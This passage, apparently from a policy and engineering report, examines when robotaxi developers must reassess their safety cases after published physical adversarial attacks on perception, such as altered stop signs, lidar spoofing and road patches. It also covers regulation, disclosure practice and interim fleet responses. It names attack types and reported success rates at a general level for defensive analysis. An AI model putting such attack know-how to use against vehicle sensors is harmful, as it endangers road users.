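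It is unsettled whether a vulnerability to altered road signs is a defect. In a leading 1975 ruling, the court looked for a significant number of failures in normal operation, and a new attack may have caused none. Under NHTSA's 2016 enforcement guidance, however, software is subject to defect law, and a security weakness may be a defect before it has hurt anyone. NHTSA wrote that guidance with remote access to a vehicle's systems in mind.

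NHTSA's 2022 *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* is much clearer about perception attacks. It advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, and blinding of cameras. It also recommends a documented process for handling newly reported vulnerabilities. No other instrument discussed here describes the altered stop sign so directly, but the guidance is voluntary.

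Federal law doesn't yet require a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require one. In October 2026, NHTSA was still treating the safety case as a topic for voluntary guidance. The agency was inviting comments until 31 July 2027 on a planned update to that guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment.

### The Jeep recall

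Research has led to a large recall at least once. In July 2015, *Wired* reported that security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. They could interfere with the transmission and, at low speed, the brakes. Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

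Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries from such an attack, had found no defect, and was acting out of caution. The recall therefore shows that a manufacturer may have to act on research before anyone is hurt, even when the harm would require a stranger to commit a crime. It is weaker evidence of what the law would have required if the company had refused.

The Jeep attack is only partly comparable to an altered stop sign. It worked over a network, so an attacker could reach many Jeeps from far away, whereas an altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. Miller and Valasek also demonstrated their attack on the manufacturer's own product, while most sign attacks come from tests on freely available detectors. The company could fix the Jeep's weakness by closing off the route the researchers had used, but a detector that misreads certain patterns may have no single flaw to remove.

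The closest equivalent for perception would be a paper showing that a named robotaxi drives past an altered sign on a test track. The company would find it hard to argue that the result was irrelevant to its vehicles. It could much more easily dispute the relevance of a paper about an academic detector, and few of the instruments described above settle how it should respond to one.

### An argument for the duty

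Where the law is unclear, there is still a general argument that the company ought to reassess:

1. The company relies on the claim whenever it sends out a vehicle.
2. The claim rested on what the company knew when it wrote the safety case.
3. The paper has changed what the company knows.
4. The company can act on the answer.

These four premises establish a duty only when combined with a moral principle. A plausible one is that anyone who exposes others to a risk because of a belief should check that belief when given a specific reason to doubt it, provided the burden of checking is small compared with the possible harm. Pedestrians at the junction have not agreed to take part in a test of C2 and cannot check it themselves.

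The premise about **reliance** holds for C1 on every trip, but it can fail for narrower claims such as C2. The company would no longer rely on C2 if it had shown that the robotaxi stops safely at every junction with the camera's sign detection switched off. A paper about sign detection would then matter much less. Few companies could show that their robotaxis do this, because road crews put up signs that the map doesn't yet contain.

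Researchers have been publishing attacks on stop signs since at least 2018, so a company that wrote its safety case in 2026 can't claim that altered signs were unknown. A new paper that only repeats an old result creates no new duty, but a company that ignored the old result never carried out its earlier duty.

The premise that the paper has changed what is known is the most likely to fail. A paper on an attack that transfers as badly as SIB gives little evidence about a different company's camera. But the company can't know this until someone has read the paper and compared it with the vehicle. The argument therefore supports a duty in stages. The company should always make this quick comparison, and it needs to run expensive tests only if the comparison leaves real doubt.

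The premise that the company is **able to act** is strong for a robotaxi fleet, because the company can update the software, change the routes or keep the vehicles in the depot. A manufacturer whose cars belong to private owners has less control, although it can still warn the owners. The lack of a technical fix doesn't remove the duty, because the company may still be able to limit where and when the vehicles drive.

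Together, the premises support a duty for the company to check for weaknesses and record what it finds. They don't establish a duty to repair every weakness, because whether a repair is required also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

### Objections to the duty

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to protect their vehicles from attackers, on the assumption that those attackers will break the law. Tampering with a road sign is a crime, so one could object that the blame belongs to the person who does it. British law, for example, makes it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment in a way that is obviously dangerous. But a driver who crosses the robotaxi's path is in the same danger whether or not the police later find the culprit.

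The fact that an attack is a crime may matter more when a court decides who pays after a crash. Courts often ask whether a third party's crime was foreseeable, and a published demonstration makes it harder for the company to argue that it wasn't. The threat of punishment deters some attackers, so the company can also give the crime some weight when it decides how much to spend, but this doesn't excuse it from reading the paper.

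Another objection, that it seems unfair to expect more of a robotaxi because humans are fooled too, is reasonable for some attacks, such as a board in front of a stop sign. It fails for attacks that researchers design to look harmless to people, because a human driver would have stopped.

The comparison with humans can also hide a local danger. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the "overall level of risk" with that of manual driving. Suppose human drivers miss one stop sign in 10,000 and robotaxis normally miss one in 100,000. A fleet that passes eight million signs a month would miss about 80, compared with 800 for human drivers. Now suppose someone alters the sign at one junction so that the robotaxis can't recognize it and only their map can tell them to stop. If the map fails one time in 100, the 400 robotaxis that pass the sign each month would miss it about four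 times. The fleet's total would rise only from 80 to 84, still far below the human figure, but robotaxis at that junction would miss the sign 100 times as often as human drivers.

A company could therefore argue that its overall risk is still reasonable, but it would need the reassessment to support that claim, because otherwise it wouldn't know how dangerous the junction could become.

The most practical objection is that there are too many papers to manage. The review by Khan and colleagues covered an average of about seven papers a year. If the true number is ten times as high, a company would have about 70 papers a year to assess. If one in five needed tests on the company's own detector and about one in 18 needed a track test, about 14 papers a year would need detector tests and about four would need track tests.

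| Stage | Papers a year | Hours for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and compare it with the claims | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Test the attack on the company's detector | 14 | 24 | 336 |
| Test the complete vehicle on a track | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 1,676 |

The hours are invented, but on these assumptions the work would occupy about one engineer. Running a track test for all 70 papers would take 21,000 hours, or about 12 engineers. The objection is therefore strong if the company must reproduce every attack, but weak if it only has to sort them.

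Other industries already accept such a duty. Under European drug safety rules, companies are expected to search the medical literature at least once a week for reports about their products. Their search is easier, because a report normally names the drug, while a paper on perception attacks seldom names the robotaxi. The work would also be harder for small developers than for large ones, because they would have just as many papers to read. Developers could share the first reading through an industry body, but each would still have to check whether the findings apply to its own vehicles.

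### The instruments compared

The last column shows whether a newly published perception attack, with no incident in the fleet, clearly triggers the duty.

| Instrument | Who has the duty | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Does a published attack clearly count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Developer that adopts it | Voluntary | Field feedback, SPI violations, gaps in the safety case | No general one | Not named, but a gap it exposes counts |
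| ISO/SAE 21434 | Organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Relevant security information | No fixed one | Probably, though altered signs are open to dispute |
| ISO 21448 | Developer that adopts it | Voluntary | Newly discovered hazardous conditions | No fixed one | Only as evidence of a limitation in the detector |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturer | Law where applied | New threats and vulnerabilities | "Reasonable timeframe"; yearly report | Lidar spoofing probably; altered signs arguably |
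| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Law | Doubt about safety or compliance over the lifetime | None in days for the lifetime duty | Not named, but missed detections are covered |
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | Not in force before early 2027 | Occurrences in service; the safety case | Depends on the type of report | No |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Manufacturer, once a country adopts it | Needs national law | Same approach as Regulation 185 | Depends on national law | No |
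| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator | Law, not yet fully implemented | Doubt that the vehicle still drives safely and legally | Left to regulations | Not named |
| US defect law | Manufacturer | Law | A safety-related defect | Five working days after the decision | No, unless it reveals a defect in the company's vehicles |
| NHTSA guidance of 2022 | Manufacturers and suppliers | Voluntary | Sensor risks and reported vulnerabilities | None | Yes, including modified road signs |

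## Updating the safety case and the fleet

Once tests confirm that an altered sign can fool the robotaxi's camera, the company has to decide how the fleet operates until engineers have a fix. The time available depends partly on whether the researchers warned the company before they published.

### Warnings before publication

Security researchers usually tell affected companies about a weakness before publishing it, a practice called responsible disclosure. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes a road patch with a dirt-like pattern that makes a car steer out of its lane. According to a 2021 UC Irvine announcement, *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, the researchers informed 13 companies that develop automated lane centring, and ten replied and began investigating.

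*On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, 2023) gives a larger figure of more than 30 companies that had begun investigations after disclosures by Chen's research group, which also worked on the lane attack. Neither source reports how many companies found their own vehicles vulnerable or how many changed them.

Some papers name the companies notified of an attack but don't report any replies. For example, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) lists Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi as recipients of its disclosure, which included a proposed method for detecting the attack.

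A robotaxi developer that is not on a list of companies to warn before publication learns of the attack when everyone else does. Researchers who test a freely available detector often can't tell which companies use something similar, so they may not know whom to warn.

A warning also takes time to process. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium promises to reply within five working days and aims to triage each report within ten. ASRG's *Responsible Disclosure Policy & Process* (2025) describes a programme that mediates between researchers and vehicle manufacturers. If a robotaxi company took ten working days to triage a report, two weeks would pass before engineers started on a remedy.

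### A weakness with no general patch

In March 2020 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published note VU#425163 on adversarial examples. The note describes them as a vulnerability in the algorithm itself that affects neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. If a network gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find another input *x*′, very close to *x*, that receives a different label.

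CERT/CC did not notify any vendors, because the note did not concern a particular product. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data, and ordinary layers of defence around the model. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee they fail. CERT/CC also warned that filtering the input does not work against an attacker who knows about the filter.

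The note is too general to contradict C2, the claim that the camera detects the sign in time. It includes no estimate of how often a camera would miss a real sign on a real approach, and its formal definition concerns tiny changes to the input, while a sticker can be large and visible. But the note does affect how the company can close a defeater. A patch can completely remove an ordinary software flaw, whereas a retrained detector may resist the attacks in its tests and still fail against others. The company should therefore claim only that the detector withstands the tested attacks in the tested conditions.

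### Exposure while engineers prepare a fix

The company can estimate how many missed stops to expect before the fix arrives:

expected missed stops = *V* × *n* × *T* × *r* × *s*

Here *V* is the number of vehicles, *n* is the number of stop signs each vehicle passes per day, *T* is the number of days until the fix, *r* is the share of those passes in which the sign has been tampered with, and *s* is the attack's system-level success rate.

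Suppose 1,000 vehicles each pass 200 stop signs a day and the fix takes 45 days. The fleet passes nine million stop signs in that time. If one pass in 10 million involves a tampered sign, the company should expect 0.9 encounters. It should expect 0.045 missed stops if the attack succeeds 5% of the time, and 0.9 if it always succeeds.

| Passes that meet a tampered sign | Encounters in 45 days | Missed stops at 5% success | Missed stops at 100% success |
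|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 4.5 | 90 |

Track tests can narrow down the success rate, but no test can measure the tampering rate. The tampering rates in this table span a factor of 1,000, and the true rate could lie outside that range. The company should therefore be suspicious of any decision that is acceptable only in the top two rows.

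The encounter rate may also rise after publication. If it increased tenfold after the first ten days, the company would expect 0.2 encounters in those ten days and seven in the remaining 35, or 7.2 in total. A private warning 45 days before publication would let the company finish the fix before any rise.

Encounters also come in clusters. Suppose a tampered sign stays up for three days and ten robotaxis pass it each day. Each sign then causes 30 encounters, so an average of 0.9 encounters over the 45 days means about a 3% chance that one such sign appears in that period. In the worst case, the robotaxi misses the stop in all 30 encounters. An indicator that raises an alarm after three missed detections would prevent most of those failures, provided the company acts on it the same day.

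### What each response changes

The company can reduce different parts of the formula. Lowering the speed may reduce *s*, while avoiding certain roads reduces the number of passes.

| Response | Effect on the argument | What the company still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep operating with a recorded reason | The defeater becomes residual doubt | The expected harm is tolerable until a stated date |
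| Lower the speed | C2 requires detection at a shorter distance | The camera detects the sign by that distance, and slow driving creates no greater danger |
| Exclude places or conditions from the ODD | C1 covers fewer roads or hours | The vehicle can recognise the new limits and stay within them |
| Add a check | A new claim supports C1 beside C2 and C3 | The attack does not fool the check as well |
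| Retrain the detector | New evidence replaces the old evidence under C2 | The new version also works on ordinary signs |
| Change the hardware | The attack can no longer reach the sensor | Every vehicle has the new part, and the images are still good enough |
| Recall the vehicles | None until the remedy is in place | The remedy works and has reached every vehicle |
| Ground the fleet | The company stops relying on C1 | What has to be true before driving resumes |

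Keeping the fleet running can be reasonable if the attack rarely works on the complete vehicle. The company should record its reason, including the tampering rate it assumed, so that it revisits the decision if someone finds an altered sign nearby.

**Lowering the speed** helps when the camera detects the altered sign late. The robotaxi needs about 22 metres to stop gently at 30 km/h, compared with 36 at 40 km/h. If the camera first detects the sign at 25 metres, the lower speed restores C2 once the company rewords the claim for the new distance. Lowering the speed doesn't help if the camera never detects the sign. It may also help an attack that depends on the tracker losing the sign, so the company has to repeat the test at 30 km/h.

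**Exclusions** have to describe something the vehicle can recognise. A company can exclude night driving or a particular junction, but excluding "altered signs" would achieve nothing, because the robotaxi can't tell when it has met one. Excluding night driving works well against an attack that needs headlights, but excluding one junction only protects against an altered sign already there.

An added check has to be independent of the part the attack deceives. *Dirty Road* tested a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot, an add-on driving system, by feeding the steering effect of the paper's patch into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes in all ten runs. Its lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. Its automatic emergency braking did not activate either, perhaps because Toyota had set it conservatively to avoid false alarms.

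Comparing two sensors is a stronger check, but a company that adds it should reopen the defeater if someone physically demonstrates the combined camera and lidar attack that Khan simulated in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026). *AD²* suggests switching to a backup safe mode when a detector recognises an attack, but leaves this to future work. The tests also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

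Filters that clean up the camera image are quick to install but have performed poorly. *Dirty Road* tested five, and at settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tested filters against a misshapen traffic cone that neither sensor detects, and the best one reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the system miss ordinary cones.

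Retraining was no better in that study. Adding attack examples to the training data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%, and a simplified form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95%. These results come from one object and older models, so they aren't a reliable guide to how much a stop sign detector would improve. They are still a reason for the company to test the retrained detector before it lifts any temporary restriction.

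**New hardware**, such as an infrared filter, can remove a whole class of attack. But refitting 1,000 vehicles at 25 a day would take 40 days, and at the assumed tampering rate the vehicles still waiting would have about 0.4 encounters in that time. Until the refit is finished, the fleet has two kinds of camera, and the safety case needs separate evidence for each.

A recall is a way to deliver a remedy, so opening one does not make C1 true. Grounding the whole fleet reduces expected failures to zero, but it is hard to justify if a lower speed or a smaller ODD would be enough. Grounding only the vehicles in one district is easier to justify after someone finds a tampered sign there, because the tampering rate in that district is then much higher than the company had assumed.

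### How a fix can invalidate other evidence

A change that resolves one defeater can create several more. Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite (2021), in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, argue that engineers must re-evaluate both the safety case and the cybersecurity case for any software update, even one that improves a function they have already assessed. They recommend building the cybersecurity case in modules so that engineers can find the affected parts more quickly.

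UL 4600 ties safety performance indicator (SPI) data to a component's version, so after an update the developer has to work out which results still apply.

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite research showing that engineers mostly trace the effects of such changes by hand. Their tool links parts of the safety argument to design models and test results, and finds the affected claims automatically. They demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle. A tool like this can follow only recorded links, so it would miss an assumption that nobody wrote down.

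Retraining the robotaxi's detector means rerunning the ordinary detection tests under C2, because even a small rise in missed ordinary signs can cause many missed stops. Suppose the new detector misses 10% of altered signs instead of 90%, but its miss rate on ordinary signs rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. Over nine million passes, the camera would miss 9,000 more ordinary signs. If the map also fails for one in 100 of those, the fleet would miss 90 more stops.

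In the same period, the fleet would encounter only 0.9 altered signs, so the retraining would prevent at most 0.72 missed stops, even if the map contained none of those signs. Preventing each failure would matter more if an attacker chose an especially dangerous junction, but the difference would still be very large. Testing on 1,000 ordinary signs would probably not reveal the problem, because the expected number of misses would rise only from two to three.

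The company also needs to review its indicator thresholds when retraining changes the miss rate. In the earlier example, an alarm after six misses in 400 passes produced about 3.7 false alarms a month across 20,000 junctions. If the miss rate rose to 0.3%, the same threshold would produce about 30. If it fell to 0.1%, there would be almost none, and the company could lower the threshold to five and still expect only about one a month. Keeping it at six would needlessly let an attacker cause one more miss before the alarm went off.

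The company also has to repeat its tests of attacks that the old detector withstood. In the rooftop tests for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 42 runs took over two hours for each car model, or about three minutes a run. At that pace, 59 runs take about three hours, and repeating them for each of ten closed defeaters would take nearly 30 hours. Testing at other speeds or in other weather would take longer. The researchers avoided longer sessions because the light would have changed too much between the first runs and the last.

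This work tempts the company to release the fix before repeating the tests. A temporary speed limit or exclusion gives the company time to repeat the tests first.

### Revising the risk estimate from operation

After an update, the company can use fleet data to check whether the risk has changed as expected. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) presents a method for this and illustrates it with an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the aircraft could run off the side of the runway. Several barriers reduce this risk, including one that disengages the network when it performs badly.

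The method combines results from before and after deployment. If a barrier worked in *a* of *m* development tests and then in *b* of *k* operations, its estimated reliability is

(*a* + *b*) / (*m* + *k*)

In the example, the barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. The operators then delayed the disengagement to get aircraft off the runway faster, and the barrier failed in four of the next ten operations. The new estimate is 30 of 42, or about 71%.

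Denney and Pai also raised their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, because each failure meant the barrier had been needed. Together, the two changes raised the estimated probability of an overrun by 49%, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category stayed the same, so a company that tracked only the category would have missed the increase. When the operators also relaxed a second barrier, the estimate rose to about 15 times the original and exceeded the safety target, although no aircraft had left the runway.

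Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. They distinguish it from changes in the environment, which include new attacks. Both could happen to the robotaxi. It would be practical drift if staff raised the temporary speed limit a little each week because nothing had gone wrong.

The method can understate the danger of an attack. Suppose the camera has missed 2,000 signs in a million passes, and then misses one altered sign on all 20 passes. The combined estimate rises only from 0.200% to 0.202%. The company should therefore keep a separate estimate for altered signs, based mostly on track tests.

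Denney and Pai's method checks that the measurements and the argument still match, but it does not yet cover changes to the barriers themselves, such as replacing one. A company that adds a second detector would first have to revise the structure of its risk model.

### A complete reassessment record

The record below is hypothetical. It concerns an attack that hides a stop sign under headlights, and it uses the stopping distances given above.

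| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A paper published on 1 March 2027 describes a marking that hides stop signs from a freely available detector at night. The marking has no effect by day. |
| Vehicles | All 1,000 robotaxis, with camera model A and software version 12 |
| Claims touched | C2, because the camera may detect the sign too late. C4, because the test data contain no such signs. C1, which depends on both. |
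| Tests | Our copy of the marking hid the sign from the paper's detector in 27 of 30 runs. On the track at night, with the map switched off, the camera first detected the marked sign at 24 to 33 metres in all 60 runs at 40 km/h. It did so at 24 metres or more in all 60 runs at 30 km/h. It detected an unmarked sign at 50 metres or more in all 20 runs. |
| Verdict | C2 is false for marked signs at night at 40 km/h, which requires detection at 36 metres. It is supported at 30 km/h, which requires 22 metres. C1 is supported only while the interim measure applies. |
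| Residual doubt | The tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5% at 30 km/h. That means up to 0.045 missed stops in 45 days if one pass in 10 million meets a marked sign. We have no measurement of that rate. |
| Interim measure | Maximum speed of 30 km/h after dark throughout the ODD, applied on 2 March as a precaution and confirmed on 5 March |
| Planned remedy | Retrained detector in software version 13, due on 15 April. Before release, repeat the C2 detection tests and all closed attack tests, and reset the SPI thresholds. |
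| Reopening conditions | Any change to the camera, headlights, detector, braking or night speed limit; a report of a similar attack that delays detection to less than 24 metres; a marked sign found in any city where the fleet drives |
| Owner | Head of perception safety. The head of fleet operations is responsible for the speed limit. |
| Date | Opened on 2 March 2027, decided on 5 March, next review on 15 April or when a reopening condition occurs |

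The speed limit covers the whole ODD because the robotaxi can't know in advance where road crews have put up a new sign. The limit took effect before the tests were complete, so three days of slower service would be unnecessary if the attack turned out not to work. The review date keeps the temporary limit from becoming permanent without a decision.

The tampering rate is the weakest entry. If one pass in 100,000 met a marked sign, the same 5% would allow 4.5 missed stops, and the company would probably need to stop driving at night. The company therefore reopens the record if even one marked sign is found, whether or not a robotaxi has failed to stop.

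### Whether to publish the record

If the company published its safety case, outsiders could find mistakes in it. They might notice that all the track tests took place in dry weather, or that the company had assumed a convenient tampering rate. Other developers with the same camera would learn that they need to test it. CERT/CC wrote in its note that companies tend not to disclose which machine-learning algorithms they use, and that this makes the effect of the weakness harder to judge.

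In *AVCMDS*, Wilson (2021), an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, described a standard cybersecurity disclosure statement for makers of autonomous vehicles. A common format would make companies easier to compare, but a general cybersecurity statement would contain less information than the record above.

The same record would also help an attacker. It lists a marking that delays detection, the time of day it works, the speed at which it becomes dangerous and the date the company expects to fix the weakness. Even a list of refuted attacks has some value, because an attacker can skip them.

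Researchers face a similar choice and have settled it differently. Those who tested the commercial cars withheld the brands. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on software that builds a road map while the vehicle drives. The team gave the details and possible countermeasures to the companies and also planned to publish them on a website.

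The exposure formula gives a rough comparison of the two effects. If publishing a record doubled the tampering rate, outside scrutiny would have to halve either the time to a fix or the attack's success rate to keep exposure from rising. That is unlikely within 45 days but more plausible over several years, if companies test more carefully from the start because they expect outsiders to read their records.

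The timing of disclosure therefore matters more than the choice between full secrecy and full publication. Until the weakness is fixed, the company can give the complete record to the regulator and an independent assessor, and privately tell other users of the same camera. Cobos and colleagues want uncertainties to be explicit so that independent auditors can judge the argument's limits, and the company can do this without making them public. Once the fix has reached every vehicle and passed its tests, most of the details are much less useful to an attacker, and the company can publish them.

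Some weaknesses may never have a complete fix, so a company could use "after the fix" as an excuse to keep them secret permanently. To prevent this, the company could set a latest publication date when it opens the record, and let the independent assessor extend it for a stated reason. Until then, it could publish how many defeaters are open, how long they have been open and which claims they affect. These figures would give an attacker little help, but they would show whether a company leaves doubts unanswered for months. They should include confirmed weaknesses as well as refuted ones, because publishing only successful tests would make the company's vehicles look safer than they are.
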